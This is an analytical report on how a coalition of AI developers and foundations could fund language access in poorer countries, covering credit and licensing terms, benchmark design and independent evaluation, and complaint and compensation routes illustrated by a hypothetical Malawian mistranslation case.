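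The clinic group in the middle row pays nothing for ten months, $2,000 for the last two months of the first year, and then $12,000 a year. Over five years it uses $60,000 worth of services, and the award covers a sixth of that. The group might find the money easily if the assistant saves a nurse's salary. If the assistant mainly improves care, as a triage line might, it saves nothing in the budget and the group has to find a new funder by month ten.

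A coalition that uses donated cloud credits can run up charges nobody approved. Under the general terms for its promotional credits, AWS bills the account for any use beyond the credit, and recipients may not sell or transfer unused credits. The coalition should therefore set a spending limit on the first day, with a warning when two-thirds of the credits are gone.

Some Kenyan organisations already operate well beyond this scale. TibERbu Healthnet, one of the participants AWS highlights, is extending hospital and pharmacy systems across more than 200 facilities that it says serve 30.4 million Kenyans. It built the systems on Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several developers. TibERbu can therefore switch models fairly easily, but leaving Amazon's cloud would take much more work.

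### The Anthropic and Gates Foundation agreement

The four-year, $200 million Anthropic agreement is much larger and gives less detail about individual recipients. Anthropic does not divide the total between grants, Claude credits and technical support. If its half is all staff support and credits, as Reuters reported, roughly $100 million is in kind. Neither partner has published how that amount divides between credits and engineers' time, or the prices used to value them. The split matters to recipients because an engineer can help a ministry build something it keeps, while credits are used up.

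Anthropic has promised several public goods, meaning resources that anyone may use. For education, they include benchmarks, datasets and knowledge graphs (structured maps of how facts relate), with the first due for release in 2026. For farming, Anthropic plans improvements to Claude, datasets of local crops and benchmarks, and says it will release "these tools as public goods". Rival developers could use the crop data and benchmarks, so releasing them would be a real contribution. The improvements to Claude would be less open, because outsiders can use Claude only through Anthropic or its partners. The health work includes connectors, software that gives Claude direct access to other platforms. Rivals may be able to use those too, since several companies have adopted the connection standard that Anthropic published.

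The announcement doesn't specify a licence for any of these goods, or who will host them after the four years. It also doesn't cover what a ministry will pay for Claude when the credits end, or who will own the literacy apps that the partners are creating for Africa and India. The partners may have settled all this in contracts. If so, they could publish those clauses with little effort, and the people working on the language commitment could use them as a draft.

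### Seeds, medicines and vaccines

Other fields have had to write terms for sharing technology that companies own and poor people need. In 2008 the African Agricultural Technology Foundation (AATF), a nonprofit in Nairobi, started Water Efficient Maize for Africa with money from the Gates Foundation and the Howard G. Buffett Foundation. Monsanto licensed genetic traits for drought tolerance and insect resistance to AATF without royalties. AATF could pass them on to local seed companies, so farmers would pay no fee for the technology and a Kenyan seed company could deal with an African nonprofit instead of Monsanto.

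The terms kept the trait free, but they could not make it useful or legal. The project's conventionally bred varieties reached farmers first, because most of the countries involved had not approved genetically modified maize. In 2018 South Africa's regulators refused a Monsanto variety containing the drought trait, finding too little evidence that it worked. The African Centre for Biodiversity, a campaign group, argued that the project would open markets for Monsanto and tie farmers to buying seed each year. It also complained that the donated insect trait was old and that South African pests were already resistant to it. An AI developer could similarly offer free access to a model it was about to retire. The Nairobi foundation still seems a good idea, because it put an intermediary between the donor and the users, and the partnership could continue with other varieties.

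The Medicines Patent Pool did more to create competition. Unitaid, a global health funder, founded it in 2010 to negotiate licences with drug companies and pass them on to generic drug makers. The pool publishes its licences. Its 2014 agreement on the HIV drug dolutegravir allowed several manufacturers to make cheap versions, and by 2017 a combination pill containing the drug cost about $75 per patient per year in poorer countries. The Clinton Health Access Initiative helped negotiate that price.

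Critics, including Médecins Sans Frontières, objected to the limits on which countries a licence covers. Companies set those limits, and they tend to leave out middle-income countries where they can charge more. Pfizer's 2021 licence for its COVID-19 pill covered 95 countries with about 53% of the world's people, but not Brazil, China or Thailand. Without those limits, Pfizer might have refused to license the pill at all. The closest equivalent for AI would be a speech model that a developer licenses to several hosting companies, so that a ministry could buy it from whichever was cheapest. The coalition's founders would then have to prevent the developer from leaving out countries such as Brazil or South Africa, whose ministries can pay something.

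CEPI, which funds epidemic vaccines, began in 2017 with a detailed access policy covering prices, data and what would happen if a company stopped developing a vaccine. Drug companies disliked it, and in December 2018 the board approved a much shorter one. Médecins Sans Frontières protested in 2019 that the new policy had replaced obligations with principles. CEPI replied that it would negotiate specific terms in each contract, because a single set of rules could not suit every company and vaccine.

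COVID-19 tested both positions. In January 2020, CEPI gave Moderna about $1 million under a contract with general access commitments, but Moderna did not agree to supply COVAX until May 2021. In June 2020, CEPI and Gavi signed a $750 million deal with AstraZeneca that specified 300 million doses. The comparison proves little about contract wording because the sums were so different, and $1 million was unlikely to give CEPI much influence over Moderna. CEPI's case for flexibility is reasonable, but outsiders can judge flexible terms only if they can read the contracts, and for a long time they mostly couldn't. An AI access coalition could set a few minimum terms for everyone, let each company negotiate the rest, and publish the contracts it signs.

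### Contract clauses that keep other suppliers available

Supplier lock-in occurs when switching suppliers costs so much that a customer stays despite a better offer. Suppose a rival offers the clinic group the same service for $8,000 a year instead of $12,000, but moving would cost $15,000 for rebuilding connections, testing and training staff. The move would take almost four years to pay for itself, so a manager who plans three years ahead would stay. If better preparation cut the cost of moving to $5,000, the move would pay for itself in 15 months.

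A data export clause covers much of that preparation. The group should be able to take away its conversations, staff corrections, instructions to the model and test questions at any time, free and in a common format. The corrections may be the most valuable part because they record each mistake a nurse noticed. A closed model that the supplier has adapted for the clinic usually can't be exported, so the group should at least keep the data used to adapt it. It should also test the export once a year to find any missing files before it needs them.

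The group can also keep a second supplier in use. Sending a tenth of its requests to another model would cost about $100 a month, and staff would learn where that model was better or worse. Donors would have to permit this, and the coalition should refuse credits that require exclusive use. If a language has only one adequate model, the coalition could pay a local builder to adapt an openly released model, which clinics could run without the donor's permission.

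A price cap limits what the clinic group pays once the credits end. The company could promise to charge the group no more than $6,000 a year for its current volume of calls for the next three years. Like a pledge, the cap should cover the service and not a named model. It should also be a fixed sum, since a percentage discount would not stop the bill from rising with the list price. The donors should set their caps separately to stay within competition law.

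The company should also give notice before it withdraws the service, raises the price or replaces the model. Many ministries set their budgets a year ahead, so 12 months would be sensible. Companies often reserve far more freedom. AWS, for example, can end the terms of AWS Lift, a different credit programme, on 30 days' notice. An exception for safety is necessary so that a company doesn't have to keep a dangerous model running for a year. In that case, the company could owe the clinic a safe substitute, or cash to buy one.

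A group of six clinics has no lawyer to negotiate these terms, and a developer has little reason to rewrite its standard terms for a customer worth $12,000 a year. The coalition could negotiate one template contract with each donor and attach it to every award. If it published the signed versions, as the Medicines Patent Pool does with its licences, a clinic in Malawi could check whether one in Kenya had obtained a lower cap.

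## Measuring results and choosing the evaluator

A clinic can check its price cap by reading a contract, but someone will have to measure whether 3.4 billion people can use AI in their own language by September 2031. The result will depend heavily on what they count.

### Five things to count

A coalition can count the money it spends, the tools it releases, the people who can use those tools, the people who do, or the people who end up better off. For a Hausa health line, these might be the $5 million spent on recordings, the finished assistant, everyone with a phone whose Hausa the assistant understands, the people who call, and the women who reach a clinic sooner because they called.

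The language commitment's goal, that people "will be able to" use AI tools, belongs to the third measure. But the joint text on the Gates Foundation's website also says that AI must work well enough "for speakers to accomplish what matters to them", which is closer to the fifth. The table uses invented shares to show how far apart the two measures could be.

| Group | Invented share of the group above | People |
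|---|---|---|
| Speak an under-represented language | | 3.4 billion |
| Have a device and a connection | 60% | 2.04 billion |
| Speak a language that passes the quality test | 70% | 1.43 billion |
| Used a tool in that language last month | 40% | 571 million |
| Are better off for it | 25% | 143 million |

If the 70% also held for people without a connection, a press office could announce that 2.38 billion people now speak a language that AI serves well. A critic could use the same data to reply that the coalition had helped 143 million people, about 4% of its target.

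The breakdown also helps with planning. Raising the connected share from 60% to 75% would bring another 357 million people within reach of a tool that works, while raising the quality share from 70% to 80% would add 204 million. The first gain is probably overstated, since the people who get online last tend to speak languages with fewer speakers. Achieving it would also depend on mobile operators and governments that never signed.

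The secretariat can report money and tools most easily because it already has those figures. It would need a test for each language to report the third measure, usage records from the companies for the fourth, and surveys for the fifth.

### Building a test for a language

To test speech recognition, researchers record a range of speakers, have people write down exactly what each one said, and run the recordings through the system. The usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of words the system got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number the speaker said.

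Suppose a mother tells a health line, "My daughter has had a fever since Tuesday and she is not drinking." A system that drops "not" gets one of the 13 words wrong, an error rate of 8%, but reverses the most urgent part of the message. A system that garbles "my", "has" and "since" has an error rate of 23%, but a nurse would still understand the message. With a pass mark of 15%, the first transcript would pass and the second would fail. A test for a health line should also count how often the system catches each danger sign, and the midwives who draw up the tool's requirements could list the signs.

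Written language needs different tests. For IrokoBench, published in final form in 2025, David Adelani and colleagues had people translate English test questions into 17 African languages. The questions cover school arithmetic, general knowledge and whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers tested 16 models and found a wide gap between scores in the African languages and scores in English or French. The best openly released model scored less than two-thirds as high as the best commercial one, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The models date from 2024 and newer ones have probably improved, so the test's design is now more useful than its scores.

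Some of the larger models did better when the researchers translated the questions into English first. Those models seem to have learned more than they could express in Igbo or Amharic, so a clinic might get better answers by adding a translation step. The coalition should therefore test the whole service a caller reaches, including any translation. Test questions first written in English also reflect what an English-speaking examiner thought worth asking, so a model could do well on them and still be unable to answer questions about cassava disease.

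Whoever sets the pass mark has a large influence on the result. The table combines the speaker numbers from the earlier language ranking with invented error rates of 12% for Nigerian Pidgin, 18% for Igbo and 28% for Chittagonian.

| Highest error rate allowed | Languages that pass | People counted as served |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 0 |
| 15% | Nigerian Pidgin | 85 million |
| 20% | Nigerian Pidgin and Igbo | 116 million |
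| 30% | All three | 129 million |

The developers and the Gates Foundation, which announced the 3.4 billion, would gain from a lenient mark. CODI's call for developers to test their systems in these languages does not propose a mark. The people who will depend on each service are better placed to set one. Midwives might insist on 10% for a health line, while farmers might accept 25% from a service that reads out maize prices. They should choose before anyone has seen the scores, for the same reason that a board should fix its weights before it ranks languages.

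### Training towards the test

The language commitment's signatories want to set benchmarks and "ensure model-makers use them". But once developers use a benchmark to guide their work, its scores tend to rise faster than the quality of the service. A developer could cheat by training on the test recordings, but it could also gain an advantage unintentionally. If the coalition's contractor records 50 Hausa speakers in one studio, publishes most of the recordings and keeps the rest for testing, the test will have the same voices and microphone as the published recordings. A model trained on those recordings will do better on the test than with a stranger calling from a market.

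The coalition can publish a practice set for developers and keep a separate test set secret, with speakers from towns that the open data do not cover. This conflicts slightly with its promise of open data, but withholding a few hundred hours would do little harm to builders. The test set also becomes less secret with use, because an outsider can test a commercial model only by sending the recordings to the developer's computers, where the company may be able to keep them. The evaluator should therefore use each test set for only one round, then publish it and record another.

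Short tests are easy to pass by luck. A system with a true error rate of 16% will score 15% or lower on about one 1,000-word test in five, if its errors are independent. A company that could take ten such tests and report the best score would pass nearly nine times out of ten. A test of 20,000 words from several hundred speakers would make a lucky pass very unlikely. The evaluator should also publish every attempt.

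A developer could also submit a better system for evaluation than the one the public gets. The evaluator can guard against this by calling the public phone line from an ordinary phone.

### AGRA's goals and the national statistics

The Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa (AGRA) started in 2006 with goals that outsiders could check. By 2020, it was to double the yields and incomes of 30 million small farming households and halve food insecurity. DW, the German broadcaster, found that an earlier goal, to double the earnings of 20 million farmers, remained only in archived copies of AGRA's website.

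In 2020, Timothy Wise, a researcher at Tufts University, checked AGRA's results against its goals. AGRA had not published results covering all its countries, so he used national figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization for 13 countries where it worked. He compared averages for 2004–2006 and 2016–2018 so that one bad harvest would not distort the result. He also combined the main staple crops into a single yield index, weighted by the land each occupied. According to The Conversation's *Africa's Green Revolution initiative has faltered*, staple yields rose 18% in 12 years, about as fast as before AGRA. The number of undernourished people rose by about 30%, according to the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP), an American group that publishes Wise's work.

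*Requiem for Africa's Green Revolution* (Wise, 2026) extended the comparison to 2024. Over 18 years, staple yields grew 25%, or 1.2% a year, compared with 1.3% a year in the 12 years before AGRA. Maize production grew 139%, mostly because farmers planted 71% more land with it, while yields rose only 40%. The number of undernourished people rose 58%, to 150 million.

According to the abstract of the 2026 paper, this number nearly doubled in the last six years. The paper's figures imply that it rose by about a fifth in that time, while the increase since 2006 nearly doubled. A population that grows 2.6% a year, roughly the rate in sub-Saharan Africa, also grows by 59% over 18 years, so the share of people who were undernourished may have barely changed. Wise reports small declines in that share in most of the 13 countries. Hunger in sub-Saharan Africa as a whole rose by 60%, about the same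 as in AGRA's countries.

National statistics can show that a country missed a goal, but not what would have happened without the programme. AGRA has argued that it was too small to affect them, and in its reply to a later evaluation it put its spending at an average of $3.7 million per country per year (AGRA 2022). Wise answers that 30 million households are a large share of the farmers in these countries, so success on that scale would have shown up in the statistics. He is right about the goal, but he also describes the study as a test of the whole strategy of subsidised seed and fertiliser, and it is weaker evidence for that. He contrasts AGRA's countries with Senegal, which halved hunger with more varied farm policies, but he chose Senegal because it had succeeded, and it differs from Nigeria in many other ways.

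The underlying data can be poor too, as Wise himself points out. For 2018, the Food and Agriculture Organization put Zambia's cassava harvest at 4.1 million tonnes, while a survey by a Zambian research institute found 1 million.

AGRA (2020) replied that the study lacked peer review and that nobody had asked AGRA to comment on the findings. It gave no yield or income figures of its own. Wise wrote in a response published by IATP that AGRA had promised him data in early 2020 and then stopped answering. He also wrote that AGRA had complained to Tufts, which found that his work met its standards. He later reviewed 1,365 pages of evaluations that AGRA had commissioned and at first withheld. In *AGRA Update* he reported that they contained starting figures for the 2017–2021 programme but no measure of change over time, and nothing about AGRA's first ten years.

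Neither side was neutral. The Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German left-wing foundation, funded the 2020 study, and a network that campaigns against AGRA's approach supported the update. But Wise used public data, so others can check his calculations.

### The evaluation that AGRA's donors paid for

The Gates Foundation, AGRA's largest donor, paid the American research firm Mathematica to evaluate the 2017–2021 programme. The donors chose the firm through a competition and published the full report in February 2022. By then AGRA no longer had a doubling target. Its looser goal was to increase the incomes and food security of 30 million households, nine million of them directly.

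*Partnership for Inclusive Agricultural Transformation in Africa, Final Evaluation* (Blair, Kimbugwe and colleagues, 2021) looked for the effect of the programme itself. In four countries, it compared changes in outcomes between districts that AGRA served and districts it did not. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed at the same pace without the programme. In three countries, the evaluation compared AGRA's farmers with similar farmers nearby. That comparison can mislead if the more ambitious farmers were the ones who signed up, and it can hide a real effect if AGRA's farmers passed on what they learned to their neighbours.

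| Country | Maize yields | Maize sales | Food security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | Rose | No data | No data |
| Nigeria | Rose | No increase | No improvement |
| Ghana | No increase among targeted farmers | No increase | No improvement |
| Burkina Faso | No increase | Rose | No improvement |
| Kenya | No increase | No data | No data |
| Tanzania | No increase | No data | No data |

The report's summary also counts Ghana among the successes, because national maize yields there rose after the programme began. Blair and colleagues describe the evidence that AGRA contributed to this rise as suggestive. They concluded that AGRA had not met its headline goal on incomes and food security, although it had reached more than 10 million farmers.

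The farmers who gained most were typically younger, male and better off, with more land and often electricity at home. Just under 10% of the farmers AGRA targeted lived in households headed by women. An AI programme could easily repeat this pattern if the first people to benefit from a Hausa assistant are men in Kano with smartphones. The coalition would notice only if it broke down its figures by sex, income and place.

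Interviews gave a rosier picture than the statistics. A Tanzanian farmer told the evaluators that his group now harvested 15 to 20 bags of maize an acre instead of two to four, yet the data for Tanzania showed no reliable gain. Farmers who agree to talk to an evaluator may well be those for whom the programme worked. A video of a midwife praising her new AI assistant could be biased in the same way.

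In its reply, AGRA admitted that results for farmers were mixed and called this "an expected outcome". It blamed drought, pests, COVID-19 and the time farmers need to adopt new methods, all plausible causes. But it also claimed yield increases ranging from 6% in Ghana to 70% in Tanzania. The same percentages appear in the evaluation, where Blair and colleagues do not count them as positive results because the estimates were too uncertain. With very noisy data, a 70% estimate may reflect no increase.

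AGRA did well on the earlier measures. It reported spending $1 billion over 15 years, helping to create 680 crop varieties, and reaching 10.1 million farmers directly and another 19.1 million indirectly. The reply explains the indirect count with an example from Rwanda, where AGRA supported the seed industry. If 35% of the country's 3.2 million small farmers use improved seed, about a million people benefit, whether or not AGRA dealt with them. People could be counted the same way under the language commitment, with every Hausa speaker included as soon as one assistant passes a test.

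Decisions AGRA had made years earlier limited what the evaluators could measure. Its farmer surveys included a comparison group in only three countries and usually had no baseline. In one survey, the village advisers AGRA had trained chose and interviewed the farmers. A follow-up by Mathematica had a larger sample of 6,777 farmers in Kenya, Mozambique and Nigeria. *AGRA Village-Based Advisors Evaluation* (Turianky and Froeling, 2025) found modest changes in farming practices but no increase in yields per hectare.

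AGRA changed its strategy in 2022 and, according to Wise, no longer lists measurable goals for farmers' yields, incomes or food security. A coalition should keep replaced shared goals on the page, under the same rule as replaced pledges.

### Access Accelerated

Access Accelerated is a closer match for a coalition of AI developers, because rival companies founded and fund it. More than 20 drug companies launched it in 2017 to improve care for chronic conditions such as cancer and diabetes in poorer countries. Beran, Ewen and colleagues (2017), in *Pharmaceutical industry, non-communicable diseases and partnerships*, objected that the drug makers' federation, IFPMA, ran the secretariat and that the World Bank was the only public body involved. Eight years later, according to *Assessing 'connective tissue' in public-private partnerships*, the secretariat was distributing the companies' money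 to five partner organisations through a closed process.

The companies asked Boston University to work out how to measure their programmes. *Evaluation of pharmaceutical industry-led access programmes*, by Rockers, Laing and colleagues, sorts such programmes into 11 strategies. Each strategy has a logic model, a chain of steps by which the work should eventually reach patients, with at least one indicator for every concept in it. For a training course, the chain might run from nurses who attended, to nurses who now take blood pressure correctly, to patients whose blood pressure fell. An AI coalition could use the same approach to connect its five measures.

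The university also runs a public website, the Access Observatory, where companies describe their programmes in a standard form. The companies write the entries, and the university's team reviews them for "completeness, clarity, and consistency", according to Boston University's *Access Observatory*. The reviewers do not visit the clinics to check the entries, so an entry can meet all three standards and still be wrong. The results that IFPMA reports for Access Accelerated mostly describe early steps, such as 4,000 health workers trained and 117 guides and other materials produced. IFPMA also reports that more than 90,000 people gained better access to services, but not how many of them got healthier. The university has put its contracts with the federation online, in Boston University's *Agreements*, which is good practice because outsiders can read what the companies paid for.

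The university's researchers could say much more about Novartis Access, one company's programme of low-priced medicines, because they ran a controlled trial of it in Kenya. *Perceptions of Kenyan adults on access to medicines for non-communicable diseases* (Onyango, Vian and colleagues, 2018) draws on the trial's baseline interviews with patients in eight counties. The researchers chose four of the counties at random to receive the programme. Rockers and other members of the team reported in The Lancet Global Health in 2019 that, after 15 months, two of the medicines had become easier to find in clinics, but the programme had no clear effect on the overall availability of its medicines, their prices or what patients had at home. The researchers published this disappointing result even though a Novartis subsidiary had paid for the trial. The result is difficult to dismiss because the counties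 were chosen at random.

In 2016, Philipp Pattberg and Oscar Widerberg reviewed the research on partnerships for sustainable development, many of which dated from the UN's 2002 summit in Johannesburg. They reported that many of the partnerships had produced little or no measurable output, and they listed regular monitoring and evaluation among the conditions for success.

### Who pays, who picks and who may publish

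The four evaluations differ in more than who paid for them.

| Evaluation | Who paid | Comparison with people outside the programme | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise's study of AGRA | A foundation critical of AGRA | None | What would have happened without AGRA |
| Blair and colleagues on AGRA | AGRA's largest donor | Other districts or nearby farmers | The results of AGRA's first ten years |
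| Access Observatory | The drug makers' federation | None | Whether the companies' entries were true |
| Novartis Access trial | A Novartis subsidiary | Four counties without the programme | Effects that took longer than 15 months |

Someone with an interest in the outcome paid for each of these evaluations, and the language coalition is unlikely to avoid this, because hardly anyone else will pay. Funders don't always get a favorable result. Mathematica reported that AGRA had missed its goal, although its client was AGRA's largest donor. But funders may still affect what the evaluator examines, and AGRA's donors asked only about the latest five years. The coalition could collect the money for the whole evaluation at the start, so that no member could cut off funding after a bad first report. If members put in 2% of a $50 million annual budget, the evaluator would have $1 million a year.

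The secretariat should not choose the evaluator, since the evaluator will judge the secretariat's own work. The board's government and community members could choose one through an open competition. They should also ask what other work the bidders do. According to Mathematica's *Increasing the Resilience of African Smallholder Farmers*, the firm that evaluated AGRA also helped it write a strategy for monitoring its later work. Such help is useful, but the same firm would be badly placed to judge whether the monitoring worked. Access Accelerated has changed evaluators. Its director, Riband, names RTI and Boston University as past ones and Results for Development as the current one. There may be good reasons for a change, but the coalition should publish them each time, because it could easily replace a strict evaluator to get more favorable findings.

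The contract should let the evaluator publish everything without anyone's approval. Members could have 30 days to correct factual errors, and the evaluator could print any remaining objections next to the findings. According to Expression Africa's *Still Failing Africa's Farmers*, outsiders got some of AGRA's monitoring reports only through a public records request to USAID, an AGRA donor that had to answer such requests. Private foundations and AI developers generally don't have to, so without a contract clause, an unwelcome report on the language coalition might never be published.

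The baseline is the most urgent decision because outsiders can no longer test a model once its developer retires it. The secretariat's record of commitments will help show whether members did their part, but the joint text contains no measurement of how well today's tools serve the 3.4 billion people. An evaluator could test the main assistants in a few hundred languages during 2027 and keep the recordings, answers and scores. Doing this before members agree on every detail of the charter would be easier than arguing in 2031 about what the tools could do in 2026.

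Measuring only against a baseline would give the coalition too much credit, because models are improving anyway. Suppose the error rate in the languages it works on falls from 40% to 18% by 2031, while the rate in similar languages it doesn't work on falls from 42% to 27%. The first group improved by 22 percentage points and the second by 15, so the coalition can plausibly claim credit for 7 points. It might deserve a little more if its open recordings also helped the second group. The comparison works only if the evaluator names the second group at the start, before anyone knows which languages did badly.

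A health ministry could test whether a new phone line makes people better off by opening it in half its clinics, chosen by lottery, a year earlier than in the rest. Suppose 40% of pregnant women attend four check-ups, and the ministry hopes the line will raise this to 45%. To detect that difference reliably, the evaluator would need about 1,500 women in each half if their attendance were independent, and more in practice because women at the same clinic tend to be similar. Few ministries can open a service everywhere on the same day, so some clinics would often have to wait even without a lottery. If the clinics with the line did no better after a year, the ministry would know before paying to extend it to the rest.

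## Giving affected people and governments a way to object, obtain a remedy or leave

Even if a trial shows that a health line helps most of the women who call it, a bad translation can still injure one of them. The Gates Foundation's joint text acknowledges that inaccurate translation could cause "misunderstanding, exclusion, or poor decision-making", but it contains no complaints procedure, no remedy for people harmed and no rule for members who want to leave.

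### One mistranslation in Malawi

Suppose the pregnant Malawian woman in the AP's example calls a district hospital's phone line to say that her water has broken, and the line's AI assistant translates this as "thrown away water". The assistant tells her to rest and drink more, when she should have come in that day. Three days later she has an infection and loses the baby. A local company built the line on an American developer's model, the health ministry approved it, a foundation paid for it, and the coalition endorsed the Chichewa benchmark the model passed.

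| Who | Her likeliest route under Malawian law | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Negligence claim, or a data protection complaint | Showing that a careful hospital would have caught the error |
| Ministry | Negligence claim against the state, or a complaint to the ombudsman | Showing that the ministry was at fault for approving the line |
| App builder | Data protection or consumer claim | It may have no money |
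| Developer | Data protection or consumer claim | It is abroad and can say that it supplied only a general tool |
| Foundation | Probably none, unless it helped decide how the line used callers' data | Paying for a service does not usually make the payer liable |
| Coalition | None | It has no legal body to sue |

The hospital is the easiest party for a patient to sue, although it probably understood the model least. Malawi's courts follow English common law, under which she can claim for negligent care but usually cannot enforce a contract she did not sign, such as one between the developer and the hospital. Complaining to Malawi's ombudsman costs less than suing. In 2019 the ombudsman published an investigation into women whose wombs had been removed at public hospitals.

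Malawi's *Data Protection Act 2024* may help her more. It covers providers abroad that offer services to people in Malawi, even free ones, so hosting the service in Virginia would not exempt the developer. A transcript linked to her phone number should count as personal data, and whoever handles such data must ensure that it is accurate. It is uncertain whether a court would apply this rule to a mistranslation, since the drafters probably had errors like wrong addresses in mind.

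She can demand a copy of her data within 30 days, which could give her the recording and prove what she said, though the act allows restrictions on this right for public health. She can also complain to the communications regulator, which must investigate if she complains within 90 days of the call. That deadline applies even if she learns only later that a machine misheard her. After 90 days the regulator may still investigate on its own initiative, and she can sue separately for her loss. The regulator can order compensation, which the act does not cap, and a penalty of up to 20 million kwacha, about $11,500 at the official exchange rate in 2025.

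The act also gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone, unless they have consented. Pressing 1 after a recorded message might count as consent, unless a court decided that a woman with no other way to reach a nurse had not agreed freely. If the foundation, the ministry and the app builder decided together why and how to use callers' data, each is liable to her for the whole loss. They must also sign an agreement dividing their duties and give callers a summary of it.

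Malawi's Data Protection Act let a minister set its starting date and gave smaller organisations another 24 months to comply. *Malawi's Data Protection Act 2024*, a guide by the consultancy ITLawCo, treats the act as in force and reports that the regulator has published a handbook.

Malawi's *Consumer Protection Act*, as it stood in April 2024, cancels any clause that limits a supplier's liability for a defective service, so the developer could not rely on a disclaimer in its terms of use. Standard contracts made in Malawi also need a translation into the national local language, and someone must read them aloud to customers who cannot read. But the act defines a consumer as someone who uses a service that somebody has paid for or promised to pay for. If the foundation bought the service for the hospital, the woman should qualify. If the developer donated it, she may not qualify and could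 have fewer rights, even though the act's definition of a service includes free ones.

Any of these claims would probably take years, and a judgment against the developer might be hard to enforce in California. The coalition could pay her first and then argue over who caused the error. There is a precedent in the compensation scheme that WHO and its partners opened in 2021 for people in 92 poorer countries who suffered a serious injury after a COVAX vaccine. Claimants did not have to prove that anyone was at fault, and a small levy on each dose paid for the scheme. On a line that takes three million calls a year, a levy of one cent per call would raise $30,000, enough for ten awards of $3,000. The harder part would be proving that the mistranslation caused the injury, so the line would need to keep its recordings for at least as long as people can claim.

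### Who can hold a foundation to account

An American foundation answers mainly to its own trustees, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the attorney general of its home state. Trustees can dismiss the chief executive or end a programme. The IRS checks that a private foundation gives away enough money, does not enrich insiders and stays out of election campaigns. An attorney general can sue trustees who misuse charitable funds. After New York's attorney general brought such a case, Donald Trump's foundation closed, and in 2019 a judge ordered him to pay $2 million to other charities.

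These authorities look for dishonesty and self-dealing. A foundation that honestly pays for a bad translation has broken no tax rule. American courts also generally don't let the people a charity serves sue its trustees, partly because a large charity could then face endless lawsuits. The courts make exceptions for people with a special interest, such as the residents of a particular care home, but Chichewa speakers, who number in the millions, would rarely qualify. They also don't vote in Washington State, so they can't help elect or remove the attorney general who oversees the Gates Foundation.

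State officials have looked more closely at the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that controls a developer. The attorneys general of Delaware and California examined OpenAI's reorganisation and let it go ahead in October 2025 on conditions that mostly concerned safety and the foundation's control. They had influence because the company needed them not to object, and speakers of Luganda have no comparable power.

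A funder can give outsiders a right to complain, as the World Bank did in 1993 when it created its Inspection Panel. Two or more people who believe a Bank project has harmed them can ask the panel to investigate whether the Bank followed its own rules. In 2015 the Bank cancelled its funding for a road in Uganda after local people complained that construction workers had sexually abused girls. The panel cannot order compensation, and cancelling a project also takes away its benefits, but the villagers made the Bank explain its conduct. The Gates Foundation could create a similar panel for its AI programmes without waiting for the rest of the coalition.

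### The Global Fund's committees and inspector general

To receive a Global Fund grant, a country normally needs a country coordinating mechanism, a committee of ministries, charities, donors and people living with the diseases the Fund targets. The committee writes the funding request, nominates the organisations that will manage the money and oversees their work. Patients can therefore object to a plan in their own country before it goes to the Fund. If a language coalition had set up a similar committee in Malawi, with midwives on it, the committee could have asked how the line handled the phrases women use in labour.

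Committee members often work for organisations that receive the grants, and government officials can dominate meetings. A 2016 audit by the fund's inspector general found that many committees oversaw their grants poorly, and the fund later started a programme to strengthen them. Charity representatives need paid time to read the documents, which volunteers rarely have.

The inspector general reports to the board, not the executive director, takes confidential tips and publishes findings. In 2016 the inspector general reported that staff in a department of Nigeria's health ministry had embezzled about $3.8 million meant for health data systems. The fund demanded the money back, and the government later repaid it. Governments have good reason to repay because the fund can cut a country's future grants by twice the amount owed.

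That threat works on organisations that receive money but would not work on a developer that donates credits. The inspector general is also better at finding stolen money than at helping patients. Since 2015 the office has accepted complaints that a grant violated basic human rights standards, but few people seem to have used the procedure. Publishing findings of fraud can also lead donors to withhold contributions, as Germany and Sweden did in 2011 after news reports about the office's findings. In November 2012 the board dismissed the inspector general, John Parsons, calling his work unsatisfactory. A coalition that wants such an office should require the consent of its community members before anyone can remove the head of that office.

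### Complaints in voluntary initiatives

*Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), by the American nonprofit MSI Integrity, examined 40 initiatives in which companies and charities set standards together, covering products such as palm oil and diamonds. MSI Integrity concluded that the initiatives had not reliably held companies to account or obtained remedies for people whose rights were abused. Only about one in eight had affected people on its governing body. Complaint procedures were often hard for a farm worker to find or use, and the initiatives rarely monitored companies well enough to detect abuses themselves. MSI Integrity thought they could still be useful for learning and building trust, but not as a substitute for regulation.

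Defenders of these schemes say they were never meant to replace courts, and that where the state is weak the alternative is often no check at all. That is a fair defence, but a coalition cannot rely on it if it promises safety to people who cannot easily go to court. The study is also better evidence of what is common among such schemes than of what is possible, because some complaints have worked. In 2016 the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil suspended the certification of IOI, a Malaysian producer, after an environmental group complained about its plantations in Indonesia. Large buyers stopped ordering from IOI, which sued the roundtable, then dropped the case and promised changes. The roundtable lifted the suspension after four months.

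IOI complied because buyers wanted certified oil. Access to the coalition's recordings would not give members the same reason to comply, since anyone can download them. A developer might care more about a published finding that its Chichewa service had failed the benchmark, especially if ministries bought only services that had passed.

Clothing brands and trade unions signed the Bangladesh safety accord in 2013, after the Rana Plaza building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. The accord was a binding contract that let the unions take a brand to arbitration. They did so twice, and in January 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly to make factories safer. A language coalition could copy this by letting a patients' association sign the service contract alongside the ministry. Developers would resist, since the brands accepted those terms only after a disaster frightened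 them.

### Leaving in protest

Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft had founded the partnership in 2016 to discuss responsible AI with researchers and charities. Access Now wrote that civil society's role was shrinking and that membership had not changed how the companies behaved. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, but the partnership would not support one as a body.

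The resignation briefly embarrassed the partnership and showed other charities what to expect from it. The partnership did not depend on Access Now for data, money or staff, and it carried on with its other members. No company is known to have changed a policy because of the resignation. Access Now could now campaign for the ban it wanted without lending its name to a body that disagreed.

The boycott of the 2021 UN Food Systems Summit was much larger. Small farmers' movements and other groups objected to the UN's partnership with the World Economic Forum and to the choice of Agnes Kalibata, AGRA's president, as the summit's special envoy. In early 2020, 176 organisations asked the UN secretary-general to withdraw her appointment. Two months before the summit, the boycotters held their own gathering, mostly online, which drew about 9,000 people.

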